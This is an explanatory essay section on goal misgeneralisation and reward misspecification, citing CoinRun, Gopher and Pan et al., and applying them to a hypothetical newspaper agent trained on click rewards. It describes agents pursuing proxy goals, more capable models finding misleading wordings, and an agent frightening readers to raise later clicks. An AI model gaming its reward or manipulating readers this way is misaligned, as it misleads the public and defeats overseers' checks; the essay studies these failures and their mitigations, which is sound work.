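Even a perfect reward doesn't guarantee that an agent will learn the intended goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left, avoids obstacles and collects a coin. The agent received a reward only for getting the coin, which was the intended goal. But in training the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

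The agent could still avoid obstacles, but it had learned to go right, which had earned the same reward in training as going for the coin. This kind of failure, in which an agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal, is called *goal misgeneralisation*. In another experiment, an agent rewarded for opening chests learned to collect keys, and kept collecting them when it already had more than it could use.

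Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found that goal misgeneralisation can happen without reinforcement learning. They gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, ten examples of sums in which the model asked the user for two unknown values and then gave the answer. The instructions told it to give the answer once all the values were known, but when asked to work out 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?" It behaved as if it had to ask at least one question before answering.

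Another example is closer to journalism. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and during training it could follow an expert bot that knew the order. The researchers then replaced the expert with a bot that always visited them in the wrong order. The agent kept following it, even though it could observe that it was losing points.

The newspaper's agent could fail similarly. Suppose editors reward only posts that leave readers with accurate beliefs, and every training story comes from an accurate official report. An agent that repeats official reports will earn as much reward as one that weighs the evidence. If the utility later publishes a false report, the agent may repeat it confidently. The reward would have been correct throughout, so checking it would not have revealed the problem.

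More varied training can help. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agent became much better at pursuing it elsewhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a later method learned the right goal without any reward information in the new levels. Both solutions apply to a game where researchers knew what they had left ambiguous. The newspaper could include stories in which an official report was wrong, but it can't prepare for every misleading pattern in its training data.

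Greater skill doesn't necessarily correct a wrong goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) explains that if an agent plans with a biased idea of what is rewarding, a better understanding of the world can make matters worse, because the agent will plan more competently towards the wrong result.

### Why a stronger agent can do worse with the same reward

An agent's ability also affects how much harm a flawed reward causes. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built four reinforcement learning environments with flawed proxy rewards. They varied the size of each agent's model, how finely the agent could control its actions, how noisy its observations were and how long it trained. More capable agents often earned a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward than weaker ones. In some cases, the agent's behaviour changed suddenly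 once its capability passed a threshold, and the true reward fell sharply.

The same thing could happen to the newspaper if it replaced its language model with a better-writing one and kept the click reward. The new model might find misleading wordings that attract more clicks than the old model's did. If this raised Δ/β from 3 to 5 in the exponential formula (illustrative values), the share of misleading posts would rise from 29% to 75%. Tests on the old model would not reveal this increase.

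Pan and colleagues studied agents in simulated environments, so we can't infer from their results how often better language models become more misleading. Greater capability doesn't seem to be a reliable protection, though. In the 2026 study of language models that traded by email, more capable models were no less likely to mislead. Capability is also separate from autonomy. If an editor had to approve a stronger model's work, the model could still find these wordings, but she would have a chance to reject them.

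### Does planning further ahead give an agent a reason to change people?

How far ahead an agent plans is part of its autonomy in the broad sense, but developers can also set it through the reward. If the reward covers months of engagement rather than a single response, the agent can gain by changing what people believe and want.

Ward and colleagues use causal diagrams to explain why an agent can score better by influencing a reader whenever its reward depends on her reaction. She sees a post before she reacts to it, so the post can affect her mood and preferences, which in turn affect whether she clicks. This incentive exists even if the agent interacts with her only once, since a post that makes her anxious may get an immediate click. The incentive is stronger over a longer period, because a reader who has become more anxious may go on clicking.

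Suppose a plain post about the water tests gets 25 clicks and a frightening one gets 20, but the frightening post leaves readers so worried that every later post about water gets 2 extra clicks. If the reward covers only the current post, the agent loses 5 clicks by frightening people. If it also covers the next 30 posts about water, the agent gains 60 clicks later, a net gain of 55.

The discount factor γ, which reduces the credit for later results, determines how much these future clicks count. Over an endless series of later posts, the extra clicks are worth:

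2γ + 2γ² + 2γ³ + … = 2γ/(1 − γ)

This exceeds the 5 clicks lost at the start if γ is greater than 5/7, or about 0.71. Raising γ from 0.70 to 0.75 would therefore make training favour the frightening post, even though the newspaper would still reward only clicks.

Rewarding an agent for clicks over a longer period can also protect readers, because the agent then loses reward when deceived readers leave. The same reward can encourage the agent both to keep readers' trust and to make them anxious.

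Bengio et al. (2025) list shortening an agent's planning horizon as one way to make it safer, because this limits its ability to form complex and dangerous plans. For the newspaper, a short horizon would remove the reward for keeping readers worried, but also the penalty for losing their trust. Ward et al. discuss two alternatives that directly target the agent's influence on people.

An *impact measure* compares a reader's preferences with what they would have been if the agent had done nothing, and penalises the difference. This requires a model of how the agent's choices affect people. Ward and colleagues cite Carroll and colleagues, who showed how to infer such a model from a user's repeated interactions with a recommender, though only in a toy environment. The penalty can also give the agent a reason to stop a reader from developing new interests, because the agent loses reward whenever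 her preferences change.

A *path-specific objective* instead gives the agent no credit for results it achieves by changing the reader. In the example, it would ignore the 2 extra clicks on each later post, so the plain post would score higher, 25 to 20, whatever the value of γ. The agent would have no reason to make readers more anxious or to keep them as they are. Ward and colleagues caution that this objective doesn't prevent echo chambers, and they leave extending it to repeated interactions for future work. It also protects only what developers include in it. If they include readers' preferences but not their beliefs, the objective will still reward a false claim that gets an immediate click.

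### Which version of the claim survives?

The goal explains why misleading content becomes more common. If misleading posts earn more reward, training will favour them however autonomous the agent is. Taking away the agent's tools or having an editor approve its work won't change that, but either can reduce the number of people it misleads.

The claim doesn't justify giving an agent more autonomy just because its reward looks right. The newspaper should first run the agent on a small number of stories, including some unlike those in training, and check the posts against their sources. A sample of 100 posts would usually be enough to tell whether about 2% or 29% of the agent's posts are misleading. The newspaper could then increase the volume gradually and repeat the check whenever it changed the model.

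Official assessments of autonomy would need to cover the goal as well. Feng and colleagues propose *autonomy certificates*, in which an independent body would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. Each certificate would apply to a particular operating environment and technical specification (for example, the agent's model, prompts and tools). They don't mention the reward. Two agents could therefore hold certificates for the same level even if one was trained to inform readers and the other to get clicks.
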